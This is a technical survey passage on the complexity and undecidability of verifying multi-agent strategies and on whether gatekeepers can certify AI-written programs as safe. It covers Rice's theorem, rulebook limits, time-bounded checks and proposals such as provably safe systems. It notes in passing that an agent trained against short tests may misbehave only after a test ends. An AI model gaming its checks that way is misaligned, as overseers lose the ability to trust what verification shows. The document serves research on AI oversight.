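A cleverer algorithm might avoid searching the joint states. If the servers don't affect one another, it can solve the game for one server and reuse the strategy for all ten, but rules that link the servers can make this impossible. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) studies a language in which a model consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, set these variables". Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time on an explicit list of states, but the paper shows that it is EXPTIME-complete for these compact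 descriptions, so no polynomial-time algorithm works for all of them.

The problem is hard because a game's variables can serve as the memory cells of a computer. A game with n variables can simulate a computation that uses n cells and runs for exponentially many steps. When two players choose the steps, such computations can solve every problem in EXPTIME.

Checking is easier when a formula looks only a few steps ahead. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, "at the next step", so a formula with three nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X operators looks three steps ahead. An algorithm can search such short sequences of steps using polynomial memory, and van der Hoek and colleagues found that checking Coalition Logic on compact descriptions is PSPACE-complete.

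### Joint moves and circuits

The number of joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 30 agents each choose between two actions simultaneously, every state has 2^30 joint moves, more than a billion, and an explicit table needs a row for each. Real software instead computes the next state with a short program. *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) therefore describes both the game and the agents' strategies with Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates.

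Deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which exactly a chosen set of agents reach their goals is P-complete when the game is given as an explicit table and EXPTIME-complete when it is given as circuits. Checking a given strategy profile is PSPACE-complete for circuits. Polynomial space is enough because the checker can follow a run while storing only the current state. For ten servers, that state takes 30 bits, three per server, even if the run passes through hundreds of millions of joint states. Compact strategies do not add a further exponential, because a game with up to 2^g states and strategies with up to 2^m memory states in total have at most 2^(g+m) combinations.

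With two agents and an explicit table, checking a given strategy and deciding whether a winning strategy exists can both be done in polynomial time. With circuits instead of a table, checking is PSPACE-complete and deciding existence is EXPTIME-complete, so checking is easier if those classes differ. The PSPACE-hardness proof for checking with circuits needs only one agent, while the EXPTIME-hardness proof for existence needs two.

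The same paper shows how easily the input format can cause confusion. In 2015, Patricia Bouyer and colleagues published an NP-completeness result for nearly the same equilibrium problem that Rajasekaran and Vardi place in P. The two results are compatible because the NP-hardness proof uses games in which only one agent's action matters in each state, and such games have small tables. A general table is exponentially long in the number of agents, so an algorithm can take time exponential in that number and still run in time polynomial in the size of its input. Rajasekaran and Vardi add that the practical systems people analyze with existing tools mostly have simple rules that never require the full table.

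### When two states look alike

In the single-server case, suppose copying can corrupt the data without any visible sign. The agent has a repair tool that fixes a corrupted copy and completes the migration but ruins an intact copy. The agent can also run an inspection, whose report stays on the screen until the agent closes it.

| State | What the agent sees | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
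| copying | copying | environment | → intact; → corrupted |
| intact | copied | agent | switch over → done; repair → lost; inspect → passed |
| corrupted | copied | agent | switch over → lost; repair → done; inspect → failed |
| passed | report "passed" | agent | close → intact |
| failed | report "failed" | agent | close → corrupted |
| done | done | nobody | the game stays here |
| lost | lost | nobody | the game stays here |

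The agent sees "copied" whether the copy is intact or corrupted. A uniform strategy has to act alike in situations the agent cannot tell apart, so a uniform memoryless strategy must always take the same action when the agent sees "copied". No such strategy wins, because always switching over loses the data if the copy is corrupted, always repairing loses the data if the copy is intact, and always inspecting sends the agent back and forth between the copy and the report forever.

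An agent with memory can inspect, close the report, and then switch over after "passed" or repair after "failed". It needs three memory states: no report yet, passed and failed. This strategy is uniform because two histories look alike only if they have the same length and look alike at every position, and the histories "copied, passed, copied" and "copied, failed, copied" differ in the middle. (Keeping the report on the screen would also work, since the agent would no longer have to remember it.)

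Ordinary backward induction goes wrong here because it lets the agent act on a difference it cannot see. In its first step, it adds "intact" to the set of winning states because of the move "switch over", and "corrupted" because of the move "repair". It then adds "copying" and concludes that the agent wins. It would reach the same conclusion if the inspection did not exist, although the agent would then have no winning strategy.

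Hidden information makes it harder to decide whether a uniform winning strategy exists, but not to check a given controller. The checker works on the model, where nothing is hidden, and searches the pairs of memory state and game state as before. A controller that receives only the agent's observations is automatically uniform.

### Memoryless strategies and the class Δ₂ᴾ

Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, collects the classifications for explicit lists of states.

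| Logic and kind of strategy | Agents see the whole state | Agents see part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, memoryless | P-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL, with recall | P-complete | undecidable |
| ATL*, memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL*, with recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using a subroutine that solves NP problems in a single step. The input to each call may depend on the results of earlier calls. Δ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE.

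Memoryless ATL fits this pattern. For a formula with one ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the algorithm asks whether a table with one action per observation wins. This is an NP question, with the table as the certificate. Some formulas contain several of these operators, such as

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F ¬⟨⟨environment⟩⟩ F lost,

which means that the agent can reach a state from which the environment can no longer force the loss of the data. The algorithm works from the inside out. It first asks, for every state, whether the environment can force "lost", then marks the states where it cannot, and finally asks whether the agent can reach one of them. Jamroga and Dix proved in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ^P_2-complete* that the problem is as hard as any in the class, which corrected an earlier statement of their own.

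ATL* is harder to check because testing even one table against a long temporal formula takes polynomial space. An algorithm can try all the tables one after another in the same memory, so searching for the right one does not raise the complexity class. For the same reason, hiding part of the state does not change the complexity of memoryless ATL*.

*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) showed that when the number of agents is not fixed, checking ATL even with full information is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for one common type of model and Δ₃ᴾ-complete for another. Δ₃ᴾ is the next class up, whose algorithms can use a solver for harder problems.

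### One agent with memory

To interpret the entries for strategies with recall, we need to distinguish one agent from several. A single agent with memory can track its belief set, the set of states that its observations leave possible. In the corrupted-copy game, the belief set is {intact, corrupted} after copying. It shrinks to {passed} or {failed} after the inspection, and becomes {intact} or {corrupted} once the agent closes the report.

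The agent always knows its own belief set, so an algorithm can treat these sets as the states of a new game with full information and solve that game by backward induction. The seven states form 127 non-empty sets, of which only eight can occur. But n states can produce up to 2^n − 1 belief sets, so the method takes exponential time. John Reif's 1984 work implies that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, though the problem is still decidable.

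### Why a team with memory makes the problem undecidable

For two agents who see different things, no such finite summary exists in general. What agent 1 should do may depend on what agent 2 believes, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 has seen. This makes the problem undecidable. For years, researchers cited unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis for this result. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

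The proof turns any Turing machine into a game. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol, and moves left or right, following a finite list of rules. In the game, agents 1 and 2 play as a team against agent 3 and must avoid an error state forever. The team has a winning strategy exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts.

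Each run of the game follows only one cell of the machine's tape, or one gap between neighbouring cells, and agent 3's choices select which one. A single run can't store the whole tape because the game has finitely many states, while the machine can use an unlimited amount of tape. All the possible runs together represent the tape. Every two steps of the game correspond to one step of the machine.

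Information has to pass between these runs when the head moves, and uniformity makes this happen. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the run for a cell from the run for the gap on its right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish the run for that gap from the run for the next cell. Suppose the head is on cell 2 and has to move right:

1. In the run for cell 2, agent 1 has to choose the action that represents this move, because every other action leads to the error state.
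2. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the one for the gap between cells 2 and 3, so it chooses the same action there. This changes the state of the gap.
3. In the changed gap, agent 2 has to choose the same action to avoid an error.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the gap from cell 3, so it also chooses this action in the run for cell 3, whose state now records that the head has arrived.

The two agents swap roles for a move to the left. If the machine halts, the team runs out of actions that avoid the error. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether the team wins, because it would also solve the halting problem.

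The problem is undecidable even for a simple safety objective and only three agents. The team's strategies in the construction are primitive recursive, meaning a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, so the result does not depend on exotic strategies. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from the agents' imperfect information.

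The construction needs two team members who each miss something the other sees. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that the problem becomes decidable again under hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the agents below it see. A supervisor that reads all of its workers' logs could meet this condition, but two workers with separate private logs would not. Limiting the agents' memory can also restore decidability.

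### Compact descriptions and hidden information together

Both difficulties arise together in practical tools. The model checker MCMAS, for instance, reads compact descriptions of systems whose agents see only some of the variables. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) classified the complexity of this combination for uniform memoryless strategies in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*.

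Their results depend on what it means for an agent to have a strategy. Under the objective reading, the strategy has to succeed from the actual state. Under the subjective reading, it has to succeed from every state that a member of the coalition considers possible. If the copy is intact, the agent has an objective strategy for reaching "done" in one step, because switching over would work. It has no subjective strategy for doing so, because as far as it knows the copy could be corrupted. The subjective reading is the relevant one for a developer who doesn't want the agent to rely on luck.

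| Logic | Explicit list of states | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, objective | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Coalition Logic, subjective | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, either reading | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL*, either reading | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may ask NEXP questions and receive the answers immediately. It resembles Δ₂ᴾ, but its questions are much harder. An agent that sees 20 yes-or-no variables may need a strategy table with 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so a certificate that a winning table exists can be exponentially long. Nested operators again produce a series of questions that depend on one another.

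The hardness proof shows that this dependence can't be avoided in general. It starts from the problem of finding the last bit of the largest solution, in dictionary order, to a formula that contains unknown Boolean functions. Deciding whether each bit is 1 is a NEXP problem that depends on the bits before it. In the corresponding game, a coalition commits to values for the earlier bits, and a challenger either tests the current solution or returns to an earlier stage to check one of those values. Hidden information lets agents represent the unknown functions, because a memoryless agent that sees only the variables y₁ and y₃ must compute some fixed function of them.

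ATL* appears to be harder to check than ATL when the game is given as an explicit list, but the two fall in the same complexity class when the game is described compactly. The extra work for ATL* comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may be exponentially large. When the game is exponentially larger than its description, an automaton of that size no longer changes the class. He and colleagues therefore suggest that MCMAS, which supports memoryless ATL but not ATL*, might be extended efficiently. However, they prove their results for an abstract Boolean format and have yet to connect them to the tool's own language.

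Strategy Logic gives strategies names and allows statements such as "there is a strategy x for agent a such that, for every strategy y of agent b, the task succeeds". Unlike ATL, it can express that a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. The version in the table can also state what an agent knows. AEXP(poly) contains the problems that amount to asking whether the first player can win a game in which two players take turns writing exponentially long strings. After a polynomial number of turns, an exponential-time algorithm reads all the strings and declares a winner. In Strategy Logic, each "there is" or "for every" corresponds to a turn in which a player writes a complete strategy table. When the states are listed explicitly, the tables have polynomial length and the problem drops to PSPACE.

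The paper also corrects a 2015 result by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, who classified the compact problem as NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL*. It identifies errors in both halves of their proof. The hardness half used a formula that looks only one step ahead, in the objective sense, and that case is only PSPACE-complete. The other half described an exponential-time procedure with polynomially many alternations between "there is" and "for every", which establishes membership in AEXP(poly) but not in NEXP. Because ATL formulas can begin with "not", the old classification would also imply that NEXP contains the opposite of each of its problems, which few complexity theorists expect.

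### Random events and partial observation

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a single agent whose actions have random outcomes that it can only partly observe. Because outcomes are random, the usual question is whether some strategy succeeds with at least a given probability.

Suppose that half of all copies are corrupted and each inspection is independently right 90 percent of the time. The probability that a copy is intact is 0.9 after one "passed" report, 81/82 (about 0.988) after two, and 6561/6562 (about 0.9998) after four. A set of possible states cannot represent this change, because it would remain {intact, corrupted} throughout. The agent's belief is now a probability, which can take infinitely many values.

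This game is still easy, because an agent that has to succeed with probability 0.999 can inspect until one kind of report leads by four. But Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide every POMDP when the number of steps has no limit (cited in Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025, *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*). With a limit, the problem is decidable because there are only finitely many histories. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most the number of states.

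*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of ATL for specifying whether a coalition can succeed with a given probability. Checking such a property is undecidable for agents with recall, even when there is only one agent. For memoryless strategies that do not randomise, it is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, the same as without chance. An algorithm can guess the coalition's strategy table and merge everyone else into a single opponent who sees the whole state. This leaves a decision problem with full observation, which is much easier to solve.

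### Separating the assumptions in finite games

Li and colleagues vary these assumptions one at a time in extensive-form games, which represent every possible course of events as a branch of a finite tree. They study the pure maxmin value, the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee without randomising. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and nothing is random, the value is 1 exactly when a winning strategy exists.

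| Assumptions | Explicit tree | Compact rules |
|---|---|---|
| No chance; one agent that remembers everything | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance; both sides see everything | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| No chance; a team whose members see different things | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Chance; one agent and one opponent that remember everything, at least one of which sees only part of the state | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
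| Chance; a team of opponents who see different things | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NEXP^NP-complete |

Problems in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there a short string x such that, for every short string y, some quick test succeeds?" Problems in NEXP^NP have the same form, except that x and y can be exponentially long.

Hidden information by itself does not make the explicit problem hard. For an agent that remembers everything, the algorithm finds each action's worst result over all the positions that look alike, then picks the action whose worst result is best. When the agent first sees "copied", switching over and repairing both have value 0, because each fails in one of the two positions. Inspecting has value 1. The algorithm takes time linear in the size of the tree. This is consistent with the exponential work that belief sets require, because a tree lists every history separately and can be exponentially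 larger than the list of states.

Checking for a winning strategy becomes harder when several agents have to coordinate without communicating. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game about colouring a graph, a network of points and connecting lines. The opponent picks two points, possibly the same one twice, and shows one to each of two agents. Each agent names one of three colours without hearing the other's answer. To win, they must name the same colour if they saw the same point and different colours if their points are connected. They can guarantee a win exactly when the whole graph can be coloured with three colours so that connected points always differ, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. A single agent without memory faces a similar difficulty. It does not know what it did at earlier observations, so it has to choose its action for every observation in advance,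 as if each belonged to a different agent.

If nothing is random, what the opponent sees makes no difference. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, the opponent can work out the whole course of the game and find its best reply without observing anything. Chance changes this, as another of the paper's constructions shows. Chance picks one of the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and the agent, who sees it, decides whether to include it. The opponent, who sees nothing, chooses between two scoring rules. If S is the sum of the numbers the agent's strategy includes, the agent's average payoff is S under one rule and 2k − S under the other, for a fixed target k. The agent can guarantee k only if some of the numbers add up to exactly k. For k = 11, it includes 3 and 8. For k = 10, no selection works, and the best it can guarantee is 9. With a long list of numbers, deciding whether the agent can guarantee k is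 the NP-complete subset sum problem. If the opponent saw the agent's decisions, it could react to each one separately, and the problem would be in P.

The ban on randomising matters here too, because an agent that always includes 8 and includes 5 with probability 0.4 has an average sum of exactly 10. If both players remember everything, computing the best randomised strategy takes only polynomial time in the size of the tree. Li and colleagues still study pure strategies, partly because such strategies are easier to predict and verify.

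Compact rules raise the complexity in each row of the table by the same kind of step, whatever their exact format. In these games, the number of moves is at most polynomial in the length of the description. Compact ATL games with full information can run for exponentially many steps and are EXPTIME-complete, so the limit on moves lowers the complexity to PSPACE.

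## Agents whose behaviour has no fixed finite bound

The undecidable problems so far were about whether a suitable strategy exists. Checking a given strategy remained decidable because the strategy came as a table, a circuit or a machine with finite memory. But many AI agents write and run programs, which have no fixed limit on their memory or running time. If a strategy can be any program, checking it is undecidable too, even in a tiny game where the agent sees everything.

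### A puzzle followed by a forbidden action

Consider a game with two states, "intact" and "lost". In "intact" the agent can wait or delete the data. Deleting leads to "lost", where the game stays. The objective is G ¬lost, and an agent that always waits wins.

For any program M, an agent can use the following strategy. At step t, it runs M for t steps, deletes the data if M has stopped, and otherwise waits. Each decision takes finite time, and the strategy wins exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could check every strategy of this kind would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

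In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this construction to AI. Their program runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then calls a routine that harms humans. It does harm exactly when the computation stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone.

The computation can also be a search for the answer to a mathematical question. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so even a very long test run would reveal no violation. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is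 safe, but no single method can settle every mathematical question that could be used in its place.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

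The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that never gives any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can work with the opposite property instead.) Choose a program q that has the property. For any program M, build a new program that runs M and, if M stops, then runs q on the input. The new program computes the same function as q if M stops, and otherwise never gives an output. It therefore has the property exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that decided the property would solve the halting problem.

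Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the program text, such as having at most 100 instructions, which a computer can check by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that important safety properties also fall outside it. A program might write a secret into memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. It computes the same function as a program that never touches the secret, but anyone who can read its memory while it runs learns the secret. Fox therefore rejects the claim that Rice's theorem shows intelligence and containment to be undecidable. The correction is fair, but a property outside the theorem may still be undecidable. For the rule "never perform this operation", the puzzle construction proves undecidability directly.

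### Which rules evidence can confirm

In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper reads each program's code to decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every verdict needs a certificate that a terminating procedure can check, but there is no limit on the certificate's length or on how long it takes to find.

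A set of programs is confirmable if some rulebook of this kind covers exactly its members. The gatekeeper can then try all possible certificates one after another and will eventually find one for any program in the set. For a program outside the set, the search never ends. Pérez-Acle proves the following for three rules:

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
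| Never perform the forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

A violation of the prohibition has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs. The checker can confirm the violation by running the program for that many steps. Compliance cannot always have a certificate, because the gatekeeper could then search for both kinds at once and would always find one. This would decide whether the program M in the puzzle construction stops, which is impossible.

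Compliance with confidentiality is not confirmable, because a program that runs M and then publishes the secret complies exactly when M never stops. Violations are not confirmable either, because a program can leak information by publishing nothing. For example, a program might publish "0" immediately if it receives the first secret, but run M before publishing "0" if it receives the second. If M never stops, only the first secret produces a "0", so a published "0" reveals which secret the program received. At any finite time, however, a run that will never publish looks the same as a slow run that is about to.

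The rule about answering requests cannot be checked in general, for similar reasons. One program responds to request n by running M for n steps. It answers if M is still running and loops forever if M has stopped. It therefore answers every request exactly when M never stops, and no finite number of answers can confirm this. Another program runs M on every request and answers only once M stops, so it violates the rule exactly when M never stops.

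Pérez-Acle also identifies all the rules about visible behaviour for which compliance can be confirmed. They are the rules that a finite record of events can settle, provided that an algorithm can list those records. "Send a signed attestation before doing anything else" is one, because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write requirements to ask for a visible act where possible. Such a requirement is easier to check, but it does not replace the prohibition, because a program can send the attestation and then delete the data.

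### The safe programs a rulebook leaves out

For every sound rulebook of permitted programs (one that covers no unsafe program), Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program q that the rulebook leaves out. The program q searches for a certificate that q is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own code.) If a certificate existed, q would find it and be unsafe, so the rulebook would not be sound. Therefore no certificate exists, the search never ends, and q is safe.

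The code of q consists of the rulebook's verifier and a fixed wrapper. A sound rulebook with a verifier of n bits therefore leaves out a safe program of n bits plus a constant. It leaves out infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them would produce a sound rulebook that misses none, which is impossible.

The constant can be large. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the wrapper added between 938 and 949 characters. The omitted program is therefore close to the rulebook in length only when the rulebook is much longer than the wrapper. The developer also loses nothing by leaving q out, because q does nothing useful.

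Someone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that q is safe and add it to the list, although the extended rulebook will then fail to certify another safe program. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a generally intelligent system for program verification as one at least as capable as a human, so it must be able to certify any explicit program that humans can. By that definition, no fixed rulebook that people know to be sound is generally intelligent, because people can certify q when the rulebook cannot. This limits what one fixed method can do, but it gives no reason to expect the method to fail on a program someone needs.

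### What a time limit buys

If every program must stop after T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and see what it does. The prohibition and the confidentiality rule then become decidable. The rule about answering does too, if the number of requests is also limited. These rules differ from the original ones, since a program that deletes the data at step T + 1 now complies.

Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can't always answer sooner by reading the code. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". A verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act within T steps is therefore wrong. On a standard model of a computer, a checker that is always right must spend T steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

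The program is short because writing T in binary takes only about log₂ T bits. For T = 2^100, T takes 101 bits to write, but the check takes on the order of 10^30 steps. Deciding whether a program breaks the prohibition within T steps is EXPTIME-complete when T is written in binary.

Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them, but answering it can take time exponential in the size of that memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it has not performed the forbidden operation within 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never perform it. A checker that is right about every such program needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case. It also needs more than m bits of memory, apart from a constant that depends on the checker.

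In the worst case, an infallible check before running a program takes about as long as running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. A faster check must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict, and many developers can accept getting no verdict.

### Admitting some safe programs and not others

A gatekeeper need not classify every program correctly. Let O be the set of programs that it must admit and P the set of programs that it may admit. It then needs a set A with

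O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If A is decidable, the gatekeeper can give a verdict on every program. If A is only confirmable, the gatekeeper can admit every program in A but may never reach a verdict on some programs outside it. Pérez-Acle proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

The difficulty depends on O. If the gatekeeper must admit every program that never performs the forbidden operation, then A has to equal P, which is not confirmable. If the only programs it must admit are those that load a number and return it, it can recognise them from their text.

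Engineers already use such sets. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel accepts only extensions it can prove safe, and rejects some that are safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a safety proof that the receiving computer checks. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in each transaction, so it replaces the original rule with one with a time limit.

A crude list can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every system in a small class of finite-state models and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation, even in a state they could never reach. This test admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. An exact test exists for such small models, so these safe models were excluded because the list was crude, not because of undecidability.

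### How often random programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle generated random programs for a simple register machine to measure how common the difficult cases are. The machine's instructions copy, compare and change numbers, jump to another instruction, publish a value, perform the forbidden operation, or return. The experiment used 200,000 programs of each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, or 2.2 million in total. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and permitted it if it had broken no rule by then.

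The correct answers came only from conclusive evidence, such as a program stopping or returning to an earlier configuration. Pérez-Acle excluded the programs that this evidence could not settle. The excluded programs may include some of the hardest cases, so the test may look slightly better than it is.

Of the programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of these broke the rule almost immediately. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 percent of those with 24. Among the unsafe 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

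The confidentiality test made one kind of error that longer runs did not remove. From 64 steps onwards, it wrongly rejected 0.03 to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. All of them publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output is always ahead of the other when the test ends.

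For each of eight checkers, Pérez-Acle wrote a program that does the opposite of what that checker's verdict predicts. The checker that ran the program for the whole time budget was right at all eight budgets, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The other seven, which included shorter runs and a search of the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps, while a similar program based on the false claim that all squares are below one million failed at step 1,001.

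Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". An AI agent's programs fit neither description well. They are much longer than 24 random instructions, and they serve a purpose. Developers who train an agent to pass a short test may also reward programs that misbehave only after the test ends. The low error rates for random programs are therefore weak evidence about such an agent.

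### From undecidable problems to uncertifiable AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses several classical theorems to argue that general intelligence and certified safety are incompatible. The main steps are:

1. A general AI system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. Safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs.
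3. Limiting the problem to finite hardware does not help, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations.
4. An algorithm can check a single finite configuration, but this is PSPACE-hard in general and may take too long.
5. A general system can rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide in general whether its safety will survive the next change.

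Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from steps 3 and 4: no verifier can be sound, complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable (running in polynomial time) at once. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes from step 5 that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe.

In a theorem published in 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures. First-order sentences combine "for every object", "there is an object" and the usual logical connectives with relations between objects, such as "computer x is connected to computer y". A finite structure is a finite set of objects together with such relations.

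To prove it, we write, for each Turing machine M, a sentence that describes a complete run of M from start to halt. The objects represent moments in time and cells on the tape, and the relations record the machine's state, its head position and the symbols on the tape. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

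Some claims about all finite structures can still be proved despite the theorem. For example, an engineer may be able to prove by induction that a protocol works for any number of servers. If a deployment will never have more than 1,000 servers of a known type, there are only finitely many configurations, and an algorithm can in principle check them all.

Step 4 needs a similar qualification, because only a family of problems has a complexity class, so one configuration with one requirement can't be PSPACE-hard. Gumbau Mezquita also states that no sub-exponential method exists if P differs from PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and the new algorithm for 3SAT shows that there is room between polynomial and exponential time. If P differs from PSPACE, the trilemma still holds for a verifier that must handle every case, but practical verifiers usually give up completeness.

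The conclusion about self-modification does not follow. Suppose the required property is that a program answers every input, and suppose a rule rewrites programs as follows. The new version first runs the old one on inputs 0 and 1. If both answers are the same number a, the new version answers a + 1 to every input. Otherwise it never answers. This rule satisfies the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem because it destroys the property for some programs, such as the one that returns its input unchanged. But if we start with a program that always answers 0, the next version always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. Each version behaves differently from the last, yet a one-line proof by induction shows that they all have the property. The theorem rules out an algorithm that predicts the rule's effect on every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular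 sequence of versions.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems and conclude that developers should stop building arbitrary ones. A developer would instead start from a finite set of components proved to have a given property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, and the construction guarantees that each has the property.

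The paper also requires every system to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. To check such a network, Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs, but this is infeasible for large L. Another method needs less computation. It runs the judge during deployment and replaces every output the judge rejects with an approved default, so that every final output passes the judge whatever the network computes.

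An agent loop breaks this guarantee because it can run forever even if each call to the language model halts. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter or similar mechanism that eventually forces the system into a final state. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned, and that a decidable problem may still be intractable.

In the server game, "copy" is sensible after a backup and dangerous without one, so the judge has to know the state or the history, not just the command. The default output "do nothing" protects the data, but an agent that always falls back on it never reaches "done". Filtering outputs can therefore enforce a safety objective more easily than a reachability objective.

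Verification also does not require an agent to halt. The agent that retries forever under unlimited faults never halts, but a checker can still prove that it never loses the data, because the number of situations is finite.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the restriction to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty to the claim about all finite configurations. But Melo and colleagues need a proof only for each system they build, not for every finite configuration.

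### One proof or a universal verifier

The impossibility theorems rule out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. They don't imply that some program's safety can never be proved, let alone that this holds for every useful program. A reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* illustrates this with the program "return 0", which provably halts, as do the loop-free programs in the dispute about verification and generation.

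Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build a safety proposal on this distinction. They want AI to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs, and hardware to run only programs that have such proofs. The proofs may be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. A verifier for the proof language Metamath, for example, has only 300 lines of Python. In a comment on the LessWrong post *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, Omohundro answers the halting objection by saying that they are designing their systems to be verifiable and don't need to verify software in general.

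Programmers have done this on a smaller scale by building an operating system kernel, seL4, together with formal proofs of its properties, though Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort". They also expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy for such proofs. Needing only one proof, rather than a universal verifier, therefore removes a logical obstacle but doesn't provide a proof for any existing AI agent.

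### Does generality require arbitrary programs?

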